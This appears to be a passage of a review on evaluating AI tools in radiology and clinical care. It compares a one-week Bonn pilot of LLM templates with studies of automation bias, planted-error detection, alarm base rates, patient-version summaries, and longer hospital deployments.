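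Experience only partly protects clinicians from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a category suggested by a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions did not come from a real system, and few hospitals would keep one that was wrong 30% of the time. However, a pilot in which the model does well on the first day may build trust in a similar way.

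A course does not remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the trial took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Those who received advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower for diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct advice. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without it. It does show that the compulsory course in Bonn did not guarantee that users would notice the errors.

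These experiments tested advice, but most Bonn templates produce drafts. The closest evidence on drafts comes from primary care. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians reviewing AI-written replies to patients' messages missed, on average, two thirds of the drafts that contained factual errors or harmful omissions. If the doctors in Bonn missed errors at that rate, the true number would be three times the number they noticed. A radiologist who has just looked at the scan may catch more errors than a physician reading a patient's message.

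Some studies found much smaller effects. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI system for diagnosing lung tissue. Accuracy got worse after AI help in only 0.6% of observations, including 0.2% where the reader adopted a wrong AI answer. The reader's final diagnosis matched a wrong AI answer in 93 observations, but in 81 of them the reader had also been wrong without help, so agreement with a wrong answer is not always automation bias. The experiments with planted errors measure how often people follow wrong advice, but the overall damage also depends on how often the advice is wrong.

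*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), a pilot with simulated draft reports, found no significant difference in error rates even when the drafts contained planted errors. But with only about 30 reports per condition, it could easily have missed a real difference.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably. Use of the templates in Bonn was voluntary, so the people who used them most may also have been the least inclined to find fault with them.

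A system can mislead clinicians even when it gives no advice. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), 259 clinicians made treatment decisions about acute respiratory failure, and wrong AI predictions made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI. Withholding those predictions restored only part of their accuracy, and they more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment. Some may have read the missing prediction as reassurance. The report correction template in Bonn carries a similar risk, because its prompt instructs the model to say when it has no essential comments, and a resident may take that as a sign that the report is complete.

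### Mistakes that begin with the doctor

In the experiments above, the error starts with the AI system. It can also start with the doctor and be repeated by the model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 versions of 8 models. Each model first worked on a case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis.

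When the list came from an expert and included the correct diagnosis, the models named that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Part of this gain must come from copying the list. When the list imitated an inexperienced clinician's and left out the correct diagnosis, the models named it 5.4 points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

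The misleading lists also contained harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps at least once in 20 runs, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting. Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the average across all models from 32.1% to 5.3%.

Lopez and colleagues point out that clinicians may struggle to detect this kind of steering because the model presents the borrowed idea as its own analysis. A doctor who sees an earlier suspicion repeated in the model's answer may take it as confirmation and see no reason to report anything.

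The percentages do not apply to Bonn, where the model was different and most templates ask it to rework a text instead of finding a diagnosis. But the Bonn model never saw the images, so if a resident describes a fresh fracture as an old one, the impression will repeat the mistake. The survey would record no critical error, and the model would have done what the prompt asked, but the patient would still have a wrong impression that reads fluently and matches the resident's findings.

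Lopez and colleagues tested three newer models with an added sentence in the input in which the clinician admitted to being unsure. This recovered the accuracy lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of good ones.

### Judgement by a panel

Independent reviewers can show how much staff fail to report. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), a review of 770 Medicare hospital patients found that 299 came to harm. The inspector general of the US health department later asked hospitals about 266 of these events, and 49% were missing from the hospitals' own reporting systems. OPEN MINDS's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries* adds that staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general's own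 summary, attributes many of the omissions to narrow definitions of harm.

A wrong sentence that a radiologist deletes before signing is probably even less likely to be reported because, unlike those events, it has hurt nobody.

Blinded adjudication of a pilot's outputs works similarly. Researchers draw a random sample that includes outputs nobody complained about. Two experts independently compare each output with its source text, without knowing what the user thought of it, and a third expert resolves any disagreements. Researchers can then calculate an error rate because they know how many outputs were reviewed.

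Experts also miss errors. To test *RadMatch*, the program that counts errors in radiology reports, its developers had a language model rewrite 100 CT reports into 300 versions with up to seven planted errors each. Two of four board-certified radiologists compared each version with the original, without knowing what the model had planted. On average, they logged 70% to 84% as many errors as the model had planted. Unlike the doctors in Bonn, who were trying to get through their work, these radiologists were looking for errors and had the correct report for comparison.

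Judging how much an error matters is even harder than noticing it. The developers intended every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists gave that label to only 29% of the errors they logged. If doctors in Bonn judged as strictly, they would not have reported most of the errors they noticed as critical in the survey.

Two judges may also disagree about the same error. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions that a program had found in 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays. At least one clinician considered 141 (56.4%) clinically meaningful, but both considered only 71 (28.4%) meaningful. A study could report either number, so it has to set its rule for settling disagreements before the review starts.

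In *OmitEHR*, 24 of the 25 summaries had at least one meaningful omission, even by the stricter count. In Brussels, physicians flagged omissions in only four of 142 conversations about summaries. The difference suggests that a targeted search finds far more omissions than users report. It does not measure how many the Brussels physicians missed, because the two studies used different systems and the *OmitEHR* clinicians worked from a list of suspected omissions.

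Experts agree more when the question is narrower. For *RadCLARE*, a program that looks for errors of meaning in Chinese radiology reports, experts marked the errors in 1,000 reports. Their agreement on whether there was an error had a kappa of 0.77, and their agreement on the type of error was 0.94 on a related measure, AC1. These figures don't measure agreement on whether an error could harm a patient.

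A harm scale makes that judgement more explicit than a single category such as "critical". In the study by Lopez and colleagues, clinicians rated the next steps using the World Health Organization's levels of harm: mild, moderate, severe and death. *RadMatch* sorts findings into critical, urgent, notable and routine, and the level can depend on why the doctor ordered the scan. Leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" is critical if the doctor suspected an embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), but routine if there was no clinical question about a clot. A panel therefore needs to see the reason for the scan as well as the output.

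A pilot also needs a baseline to compare its error rate with. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists rated each report. They found wrong sentences in 12.3% of the AI reports and 11.0% of the radiologists' reports, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### What only the user knows

A panel cannot replace the users, because it sees only the documents it receives. In Brussels, a doctor could say that the note about palliative care was true, though a panel comparing the answer with the record would have counted it as a hallucination. Another doctor commented that a patient had received cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug. If the documents the assistant retrieved did not mention that treatment, a panel working from the same documents would have found nothing wrong.

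Users also notice faults in the service around the model. One asked why the assistant seemed to see imaging reports but not pathology reports, and the cause was an indexing fault. Others reported an answer in Spanish and a request with no response after three minutes. One physician explained, letter by letter, which parts of a bleeding-risk score the assistant had misread, in enough detail for a developer to rewrite the prompt.

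Reports of this kind are most useful for finding out what goes wrong, and a single one can be enough to justify a repair.

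## What do controlled tests of the same tasks show?

A doctor in Bonn who pasted a draft into the report correction template and got two comments back could not tell whether the draft contained two mistakes or five. The survey asked about errors in the model's answers, so it would probably have missed mistakes that neither the doctor nor the model spotted. In a controlled test, researchers know how many mistakes there are because they planted them or a colleague has already corrected them.

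### Finding mistakes in reports

Radiologists in Bonn ran a controlled test before the pilot, and six of the pilot's eleven authors took part. *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports* (Salam, Stüwe and colleagues, 2025) used 120 reports modelled on real ones. A resident planted 397 errors in 100 of them, such as wrong units, missing words and impressions that contradicted the findings, and left the other 20 unchanged. GPT-4o found 88% of the errors and GPT-4 found 83%. Two open-weights models, Llama 3-70b and Mixtral 8x22b, found 79% and 73%.

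The four models read each of the 20 untouched reports and raised one false alarm in 80 readings. That count is too favorable because Salam and colleagues excluded suggestions for improvement. One model suggested converting the size of a kidney stone from 9 × 13 mm to 0.9 × 1.3 cm. A radiologist with a full worklist would probably regard this as a false alarm, even if the model labels it as a suggestion.

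Two teams in China have tested DeepSeek-R1, the model used in the pilot. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) planted 127 errors in 100 emergency reports and mixed them with 100 clean ones. With instructions alone, DeepSeek-R1 found 51% of the errors, more than any of the other four models tested. In a random half of the reports, which contained 64 errors, it found 39 (60.9%) with instructions alone and 54 (84.4%) when the prompt also included six example reports. Adding six examples to a template costs a hospital almost nothing, so this would be worth testing before any change of model.

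Twelve radiologists, split into two groups of six to match the two versions of the prompt, read the same 100 reports. In the group matched to the prompt with examples, the two senior radiologists found 94% and 84% of the errors, the two attending radiologists 70% and 69%, and the two residents 53% and 52%. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as a senior radiologist and clearly better than a resident, which is encouraging for a pilot in which most participants were residents. On 100 reports from two other hospitals, the model found 95% of the 60 errors.

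Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, collected 4,480 reports that radiologists had later changed, so the errors came from ordinary work rather than being planted. DeepSeek-R1 found 89% of the 1,431 errors in the main test set, more than any of the seven other models. On a smaller set with 120 errors, it found 83%, while two junior radiologists averaged 80% and two senior ones averaged 78%. It raised false alarms on 3% of the clean reports, while the senior radiologists raised none.

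The 89% is probably too high for two reasons. First, Zhou and colleagues dropped misdiagnoses, disputed cases and every report whose error nobody could verify without the images. They kept only 1,363 of the 4,480 reports, so the figure applies to mistakes that a careful reader can find in the text. Second, a junior radiologist drew up the list of errors with help from language models, including DeepSeek-R1. A senior radiologist checked the list, but an error that everyone missed at this stage could not count against the model.

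*GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reported much worse results. The researchers made four versions of each of 256 reports, with one planted error per version. GPT-4.1 recognised that there was an error in 66.5% of the 1,024 versions, and Llama 3.3 in 54.0%. Both models did best on inappropriate recommendations, such as an urgent scan for a patient with a normal X-ray. They did worst on physically impossible findings, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain. GPT-4.1 caught 46% of these in CT reports and 34% in MRI reports.

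The relevant figures for impossible findings are the detection rates, which are poor at 34% and 46%. The paper's discussion gives a failure rate of more than 90%, but this counts an error as missed even if the model flagged the report but put the error in the wrong one of four categories. A radiologist who gets an alert will reread the report whatever the label.

The design has other weaknesses. Every report contained an error, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. No radiologist took the test for comparison. Some errors may also be impossible to find. One example moves a brain lesion from the right frontal lobe to the left, which nobody can notice without the images unless the report mentions the side again.

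Results varied even for the same model. GPT-4o found 88% of the errors in the Bonn test, 76% in Zhou and colleagues' test and 33% in Shen and colleagues' test. The prompts, languages and kinds of error all differed, so a hospital cannot rely on these figures to predict how many errors its own template will find.

### What an alarm is worth

In most of these tests, at least half of the reports contained a mistake. Mistakes are much rarer in ordinary work, so a smaller share of the program's alarms would be correct there, even if it were just as good at telling reports with mistakes from those without.

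A proofreading program's sensitivity is the share of faulty reports it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean reports it does not flag. Suppose a program with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90% checks 10,000 reports.

| Reports that contain an error | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,250 | 500 | 89% |
| 5% | 425 | 950 | 31% |
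| 1% | 85 | 990 | 8% |

When half of 10,000 reports are faulty, the program flags 85% of the 5,000 faulty reports and 10% of the 5,000 clean ones. When 5% are faulty, it flags the same percentages of 500 faulty reports and 9,500 clean ones, so about two alarms in three are wrong. A doctor who uses the program in the second situation may reasonably conclude that it is bad, although the program is the same in every row.

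Tests on real reports show the same drop. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 reports from a hospital database, with no planted errors. With a single prompt, a model flagged 192 reports, and reviewers confirmed an error in 12 of them (6.3%), which is 15 false alarms for each real error. The team then divided the work into three steps. A small model removed headers and other text outside the findings and impression, a stronger model listed possible errors, and a separate prompt checked each one. This version flagged 88 reports, and 14 of them contained a real error (15.9%).

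Most of the cost came from reviewing the flagged reports. At an assumed fee of $3 per flagged report, the total cost for 1,000 reports fell from $586 to $270, of which the models accounted for less than $6. The cost per confirmed error fell from $49 to about $19. The reviewers read only the flagged reports, so nobody knows how many errors either version missed.

Sun, Teichman and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, fine-tuned a Llama model on chest X-ray reports and tested it on a set in which half of the reports contained errors. Between 83% and 91% of its flags were correct, depending on the type of error. They then ran this model and GPT-4 on 55,339 real reports and kept the 606 in which both models flagged the same type of error. Two radiologists reviewed 200 of these, and both confirmed the error in 99 (49.5%).

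At least one of the two radiologists confirmed the error in 163 of the 200 reports (81.5%), so they disagreed about 64. The program's alarms were correct about half or four fifths of the time, depending on whether confirmation by one radiologist is enough. Neither percentage is exactly the rate for all 606, because the team picked 50 reports for each of four error types. Yifan Peng, one of the researchers, cautions in RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports* that the models may perform differently on reports other than chest X-rays.

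Shen and colleagues finished their study with 800 real emergency reports. DeepSeek-R1 flagged 207, and two senior radiologists confirmed an error in 117 (56.5%). In the planted test with examples, 91.5% of its alarms had been correct. Errors were rarer in the real reports, but this explains only part of the drop. The model also raised false alarms more often, on 90 of the 800 reports (11%) compared with 5 of 100 in the planted test. At the 5% rate, it would have raised about 40 false alarms, and 75% of its alarms would have been correct. The 5% rate may have been due to chance, though, because in the team's first test, with instructions alone, the model raised false alarms on 16.5% of 200 reports.

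Shen and colleagues judged that acting on 17 of the 90 false alarms would have improved the report, for example by moving a relevant finding into the impression. Most of the serious false alarms were suggestions to add trivial findings to the impression.

An alarm was correct more than half the time in Shen and colleagues' reports and at most 16% of the time in Kim and colleagues' reports. Much of this difference probably comes from the stage of the reports. Shen and colleagues describe their 800 reports as verified in the abstract but unverified in the methods section. Unverified makes more sense, because they compared the model's comments with later, reviewed versions. Drafts contain more mistakes than reports that a senior radiologist has checked. In Bonn, residents used the template while writing, when errors are most common. If the hospital ran it every night on signed reports, most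 of its alarms would probably be wrong.

### Three impressions of the same scan

In the pilot, impressions had the lowest quality rating and the most users reporting critical errors. *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested the same step under much better control. It compared three impressions for each of 200 CT reports on cancer patients: the radiologist's original, one by GPT-4.1 and one by Rad AI's commercial system. Several of the researchers work for Rad AI, and the company had trained its system on two to five years of reports by the same radiologists.

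Ten clinicians rated the impressions without knowing who or what had written them. Four were the radiologists who had written the original reports, three were other radiologists, and three were oncologists, who use such reports to treat patients.

GPT-4.1 is the closest of the three to the Bonn setup because it is a general model that worked only from a prompt. On a scale from 1 to 3, the original radiologists rated its impressions about as correct as their own (2.87 against 2.85) but much less concise (1.30 against 2.75). Its impressions averaged 75 words, compared with 41 for theirs. Both groups of radiologists strongly preferred the shorter impressions. The oncologists had no clear preference, though they found GPT-4.1's impressions slightly clearer.

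Part of the low rating in Bonn could therefore come from style. A radiologist who has to cut an impression by half will score it poorly for both quality and ease of editing, even if every sentence is true. Nowak and colleagues could check this by comparing the lengths of the model's impressions and the final ones, if they still have the text.

Style does not explain the critical errors that three Bonn doctors reported. Phadke and colleagues' raters rated the likelihood of harm between 1.01 and 1.14 on average, where 1 is the lowest score, and the radiologists' own impressions did no better than the models'. But an average of 1.01 over 200 impressions could include two or three that worried the rater, and a rate of 1% would be high for a department that writes hundreds of impressions a day. Omissions are also easier to notice with the images fresh in mind. The Bonn doctors had just looked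 at the scan, while the original radiologists in the cancer study rated their cases at least six months after the study period ended.

Measured agreement between raters was also low for correctness and clinical usefulness. Phadke and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.67 for conciseness but only 0.03 for correctness among the independent radiologists, and −0.09 for clinical usefulness among the oncologists. Like kappa, alpha drops when nearly all ratings fall into the top category, so the raters may have agreed more than 0.03 suggests. But if nearly every impression gets the top mark, the scale cannot separate a good impression from a slightly flawed one.

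The independent radiologists liked the impressions from Rad AI's own system about as much as the originals, and the original radiologists only slightly preferred their own. Because the company was involved in the study, an independent replication would be useful. Outsiders who want to recheck the ratings have to request the data from the researchers. The blinding was also probably imperfect, because GPT-4.1's impressions were twice as long as the other two and so easy to spot. This is a bigger problem for GPT-4.1's score than for Rad AI's.

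### Versions for patients

None of the seven Bonn doctors who used the simplification template reported a critical error. Yee, in *LLMs improve patient comprehension of oncologic CT reports*, describes a Munich trial that tested simplified reports on patients. Of 200 adults with cancer, 100 received the standard report of their CT scan and 100 received a version simplified by Llama 3.3. The median reading time was two minutes for the simplified reports, compared with seven for the standard ones, and patients found the simplified reports much clearer. Simplification lowered the average reading level from college level to about the end of middle school.

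Radiologists found factual errors in 6% of the simplified reports, omissions in 7% and inappropriate additions in 3%. These rates are consistent with the absence of critical errors in Bonn. If 6% of texts contain a factual error, there is a 65% chance that seven texts would contain none, and many factual errors would not count as critical.

Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, found far more problems because they deliberately tested for them. They changed words in the impressions of 300 reports, for example from "mild" to "severe", and asked six models for a patient version of each. A faithful summary should reflect the change. GPT-5 judged the summaries against the source text.

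GPT-5-mini, the best of the six models, missed 8% of changes to disease names, but 24% of changes to anatomy, 22% of changes to the radiologist's certainty and 21% of changes to descriptive words. It lost the word "suspicious" about half the time. The patient would usually read about the right disease but might not learn whether it was mild or merely possible. These miss rates are probably somewhat too high, because the program searched the judge's list for the exact changed word, which a good plain-language summary often replaces.

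GPT-5, used as the judge, flagged hallucinations in 28% to 30% of GPT-5-mini's summaries of reports with changed words, and in more than 60% of those by the two smallest models. To check its judgments, two radiology residents independently rated whether 105 of GPT-5-mini's summaries contained a hallucination. Their macro-F1, which averages agreement on "yes" and on "no", was 0.46, no better than the roughly 0.5 expected from random labels. If a hospital asks one doctor to count hallucinations in patient versions, the count will depend mostly on which doctor it asks.

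At least two of the three raters (the residents and GPT-5) found a hallucination in 66 summaries, or 63% of the sample. This is about twice the rate from GPT-5's ratings of the same model and prompt in the main test. The 66 summaries contained 100 hallucinations, of which 45 were follow-up recommendations that were not in the report, two were invented diseases and none was an invented body part.

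The difference between 3% and 63% thus depends largely on whether unsupported advice is counted. Some of this advice, such as a suggestion to discuss the result with a doctor, may have been harmless, but a made-up recommendation for another scan would not be. These results support the Bonn template's rule against next steps that are not in the report. The rule may not be enough, because a detailed prompt lowered GPT-5-mini's hallucination rate only from 30.1% to 28.1%.

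### Guidelines, codes and translation

There is much less evidence on the other Bonn tasks. For guideline use, *Supporting Radiology Resident Education and Clinical Decision-Making With Large Language Models* cites an earlier comparison in which DeepSeek-R1 and ChatGPT-o1 did about equally well at applying RECIST, a set of rules for judging from measurements whether a cancer is shrinking or growing, to CT reports. RECIST is not one of the four schemes in the Bonn template, and equal performance does not show how often either model was wrong.

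On diagnosis coding, the studies that Nowak and colleagues cite tested models working from memory, which is harder than choosing from the template's list of 100 codes. Nowak and colleagues conclude that coding without a doctor at the screen would need additional tools, such as a search in a validated database of codes. In Bonn, the most likely remaining error is a real code from the list that does not fit the patient. A hospital could measure how often this happens with little effort by running the template on old reports that its coders have already processed.

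AuntMinnieEurope's *Can AI-generated translations be trusted for reports?* describes a study from University Hospital Cologne in which GPT-4o translated German radiology reports into English, French, Spanish and Russian. Each translation took less than 25 seconds. The most common errors were abbreviations left in German and overly literal wording. The Bonn prompt instructs the model to leave doubtful abbreviations unchanged, so it would produce some of these errors by design. Readers can at least see when an abbreviation hasn't been translated, but they would not notice a wrong guess.

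### What control buys and what it costs

The main advantage of a controlled test is that researchers know both the right answers and the number of cases. Shen and colleagues could therefore report that DeepSeek-R1 found 54 of 64 errors (95% interval 73% to 92%). The pilot has no comparable rate for any of its templates.

Controlled tests also allow fair comparisons, because several models and several people can work on the same cases. Huang and colleagues reviewed 101 studies of systems that write medical reports. In one, readers rated chest X-ray reports by an AI system and by radiologists, and marked missed findings in 18.5% of their ratings of the AI reports and 17.8% of their ratings of the radiologists' reports. People can also do worse than the model. In Sohn Lab's *Large Language Models Improve Clinical History Summarization for Radiology*, models wrote the reasons for a scan from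 patients' records, and 20 radiologists judged these more complete and more factual than the reasons the referring doctors had supplied.

Blinding removes another problem with the pilot, in which doctors rated a system their colleagues had built and knew every text came from the model.

Controlled tests use cases that are less like ordinary work. Researchers can plant only the errors they think of. If they use real errors, as Zhou and colleagues did, they have to discard those that nobody can confirm or rule out from the text, which may include the most dangerous ones. Readers in a test also know that they are looking for mistakes, while a resident on a night shift often reads drafts between phone calls. Shen and colleagues, whose radiologists went through 100 reports in an online survey, acknowledge that being observed may have improved the radiologists' performance.

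In a controlled test, doctors also don't choose when to use the tool. Phadke and colleagues drew their 200 reports at random, so their results describe the average cancer CT. In Bonn, doctors decided which reports to paste in. They would see more errors than in a random sample if they used the impression template mainly for long, complicated reports, and fewer if they used it mainly for routine scans. Neither kind of study alone can show how much this choice affects the error rate, but a hospital could rerun the template on a random sample of the same week's reports and compare the error rates.

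### A hundred and one studies

Many controlled tests are at high risk of bias. Huang and colleagues reviewed 101 studies and rated none at low risk, 15 at moderate risk, 72 at high risk and 14 at serious risk. Only five studies took place in real workflows or were prospective, meaning that researchers planned the test before collecting the cases. Only 36 reported any outcome that matters directly to clinicians, such as errors, acceptance or time. Many of the others measured how closely the wording resembled a reference report, and a report can score very well on that measure even if it puts the tumour on the wrong side.

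Of the 68 studies that tested a system on existing data, Huang and colleagues rated 66 at high risk and two at serious risk for how they handled failed outputs. If a model returns nothing for five reports in a hundred and the researchers leave those out without saying so, its error rate looks lower than it is.

The reviewers planned to pool the results but could not, because no two studies measured the same outcome in a comparable way. They rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for acceptance, preference, safety and workflow. The review covers systems that write reports, drafts and impressions, so its conclusions do not apply directly to proofreading or patient versions. It also excludes preprints, and therefore some of the newest work.

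The table sets the pilot beside the controlled tests. It omits follow-up reports and emails, which none of these studies tested.

| Task | Pilot in Bonn | Controlled tests | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report correction | 2 of 18 users reported a critical error | DeepSeek-R1 found 51% to 95% of errors; 56.5% of its alarms on real reports were correct (Shen and colleagues) | Agree that a doctor must check the comments; the pilot could not measure missed errors |
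| Impressions | Lowest quality rating; 3 of 16 users reported critical errors | GPT-4.1 as correct as radiologists, but nearly twice as long (Phadke and colleagues) | Agree that radiologists dislike the drafts; clash on errors |
| Simplification | No critical errors from 7 users | Factual errors in 6% of reports, omissions in 7% (Yee) | Compatible, because seven users are too few to rule out such rates |
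| CT report structuring | 1 of 5 users reported a critical error | At least 7% of DeepSeek-R1's structured ultrasound drafts fell short of the top grade (Zhang and colleagues) | Not comparable: different scans and a different definition of error |
| Linguistic correction | No critical errors from 13 users | Four models found 75% of planted typing errors on average (Salam and colleagues) | Not comparable: the test did not count changes of meaning |
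| Guideline recommendation | No critical errors from 10 users | DeepSeek-R1 and ChatGPT-o1 about equal on RECIST | Not comparable: different rules and no error rate |
| ICD-10 coding | 1 of 9 users reported a critical error | Invented codes when models work from memory (Nowak and colleagues) | Not comparable: the template supplied a list |
| Translation | No critical errors from 2 users | Abbreviations left in German, literal wording (AuntMinnieEurope) | Not comparable: only two users, and a different model |

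## What changes with a longer study or a comparison group?

The busiest hour of the Bonn pilot was on its first morning. The doctors may have had many reports to write, or they may have wanted to see what the new tool could do. If they were curious, use over the rest of the year would differ from use in the week that Nowak and colleagues measured.

Factors other than the model's quality could have affected the ratings. New tools are interesting for a while, which raises scores. Doctors also need practice to learn which reports are worth pasting in, so scores from the first week may be too low. The 22 participants may have been keener on language models than their colleagues, and the week may have brought unusually simple or difficult scans. Some of these effects raise the ratings and others lower them, so it isn't clear whether a one-week result is too high or too low.

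A longer study shows whether use and opinions change after the novelty wears off. A comparison group is needed to show what would have happened without the tool.

### Two months at Mayo Clinic

*Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* (Souaid, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) followed a Mayo Clinic division that treats hospital inpatients. Its clinicians could opt in to ChatGPT Enterprise in January and February 2026. The first survey went out after at least a week of access, about the length of the Bonn pilot, and the second at the end of the two months.

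| | First survey | Final survey |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with access | 28 | 35 |
| Clinicians who answered | 20 (71.4%) | 17 (48.6%) |
| Median prompts per workday | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Net promoter score | +20.0 | +11.8 |
| Used it for clinical reasoning | 11 (55%) | 5 (29%) |
| Worried about privacy or data security | 4 (20%) | 7 (41%) |

The net promoter score is based on how likely people say they are to recommend a product, from 0 to 10. It is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less. The fall from +20.0 to +11.8 is weak evidence of cooling enthusiasm because it depends on very few people. Five clinicians gave a low score in each survey, while the number of high scores fell from nine to seven. If one of the five low scorers in the final survey had answered 9 instead, the net promoter score would have risen to +23.5. The median answer rose from 7.5 to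 8.0.

Clinicians' reported uses of the tool changed over the study. At the end, the most common were documentation and summaries (47%) and research or project work (41%). Souaid and colleagues suggest that clinicians first try a tool on many tasks and then keep the ones where it is quick, helpful and less risky. That is plausible, but the surveys were anonymous, so nobody can match a person's first answers to their last. Up to seven of the 17 final answers may have come from clinicians who joined after the start, and those who had used the tool for clinical reasoning may have stopped answering surveys. Even if the two surveys had reached separate groups of people, a difference as large as 11 of 20 against 5 of 17 would arise by chance nearly one time in five.

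If the explanation is right, clinicians in a one-week pilot are still trying the tool on tasks it does badly. If the Bonn pilot had lasted two months, some doctors would presumably have stopped using the poorly rated impressions template, and the weekly number of critical errors would have fallen without any improvement in the model.

### Fourteen months in Boston

Boston Children's Hospital opened a chatbot called InternalGPT to its staff in December 2023. Rader, Rai and colleagues (2026) analysed 14 months of its logs in *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot*, so their usage figures do not depend on staff members' memory.

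Of about 15,800 employees, 2,149 (13.6%) asked for access to the chatbot. A third of them (721) never logged in, and 294 logged in but never sent it anything. The other 1,134, or 7% of the staff, used it at least once. Use per person fell after the first month and then levelled off. Among the 823 users who had held an account for six months or more, 362 (44%) were active in only one or two of those months. A survey at the end of their first week would have counted them the same as other users.

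The researchers asked people who had never started using the chatbot, or had soon stopped, for their reasons and got 142 replies. Half said they had not had time to explore it, and 22% could not work out how to use it. Only 4% said that it had not solved their problem or that its output was not useful. The ready-made templates in Bonn should help people who don't know what to type, but a good quality rating after a week doesn't guarantee that people will still be using the tool months later.

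The top fifth of users accounted for 69% of the text the chatbot processed, and the bottom half for under 6%. In a pilot with 22 participants, the top fifth is four or five people, so the total can change noticeably if one of them takes a week's holiday.

### Who answers the survey

In the Boston study, Rader and colleagues also emailed the 461 people who used the chatbot regularly and asked how much more productive it made them, on a scale from −100% to 100%. Unlike the time question in Bonn, this one let people report a loss. The average answer was a gain of 30%, but only 92 people (20%) replied.

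To allow for this, the researchers calculated a range. If the people who did not reply gained as much as those who did, the chatbot was worth $18.9 million a year. If they gained a sixth as much, it was worth $6.3 million, and the average gain among regular users fell to about 10%. If they gained nothing, the same arithmetic gives $3.8 million and an average gain of 6%. All three estimates depend on how well 92 people can judge their own productivity. Rader and colleagues describe the result as perceived effort reduction, not measured output or cost savings.

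*Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system similar to Bonn's at another German university hospital, University Medicine Magdeburg. The hospital launched an open model on its own server in March 2025. The model produced about 25 tokens a second, the same speed as in Bonn. Two months after the launch, the hospital surveyed registered users and received 91 complete responses.

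Forty of the 91 (44%) said that the system saved them at least half an hour a week. But 322 people had registered, out of a target group of 1,484. If nobody else saved that much time, the share is 12% of registered users and less than 3% of the target group. The true shares probably lie between these minimums and 44%. At the three minutes per impression that doctors in Bonn estimated, saving half an hour a week would take ten impressions, which is plausible. However, people who used the Magdeburg system more often did not clearly report saving more time, so some of the answers may reflect general goodwill.

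Every participant in Bonn completed the survey, a far better response rate than any of these. But the selection happened earlier, when 22 doctors joined the pilot. In Brussels, too, the pilot volunteers were much more willing to rate answers than the staff who received the assistant later.

### Half the clinicians in each clinic

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, works in the background while the clinician fills in the patient's record. OpenAI's GPT-4o checks each step and returns green for no concerns, yellow for advice that the clinician can open or ignore, or red for a serious problem that the clinician must acknowledge before going on.

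*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 11 weeks in early 2025. Penda randomly gave it to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. After a few clinicians left, 57 had the tool and 49 did not. The abstract reports 39,849 patient visits, but the visits in the two groups add up to 39,579.

The tool also ran in the background for the 49 clinicians without access to it, so the researchers could count the warnings they would have received.

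108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing about the tool or the study. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The paper's figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 34% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%.

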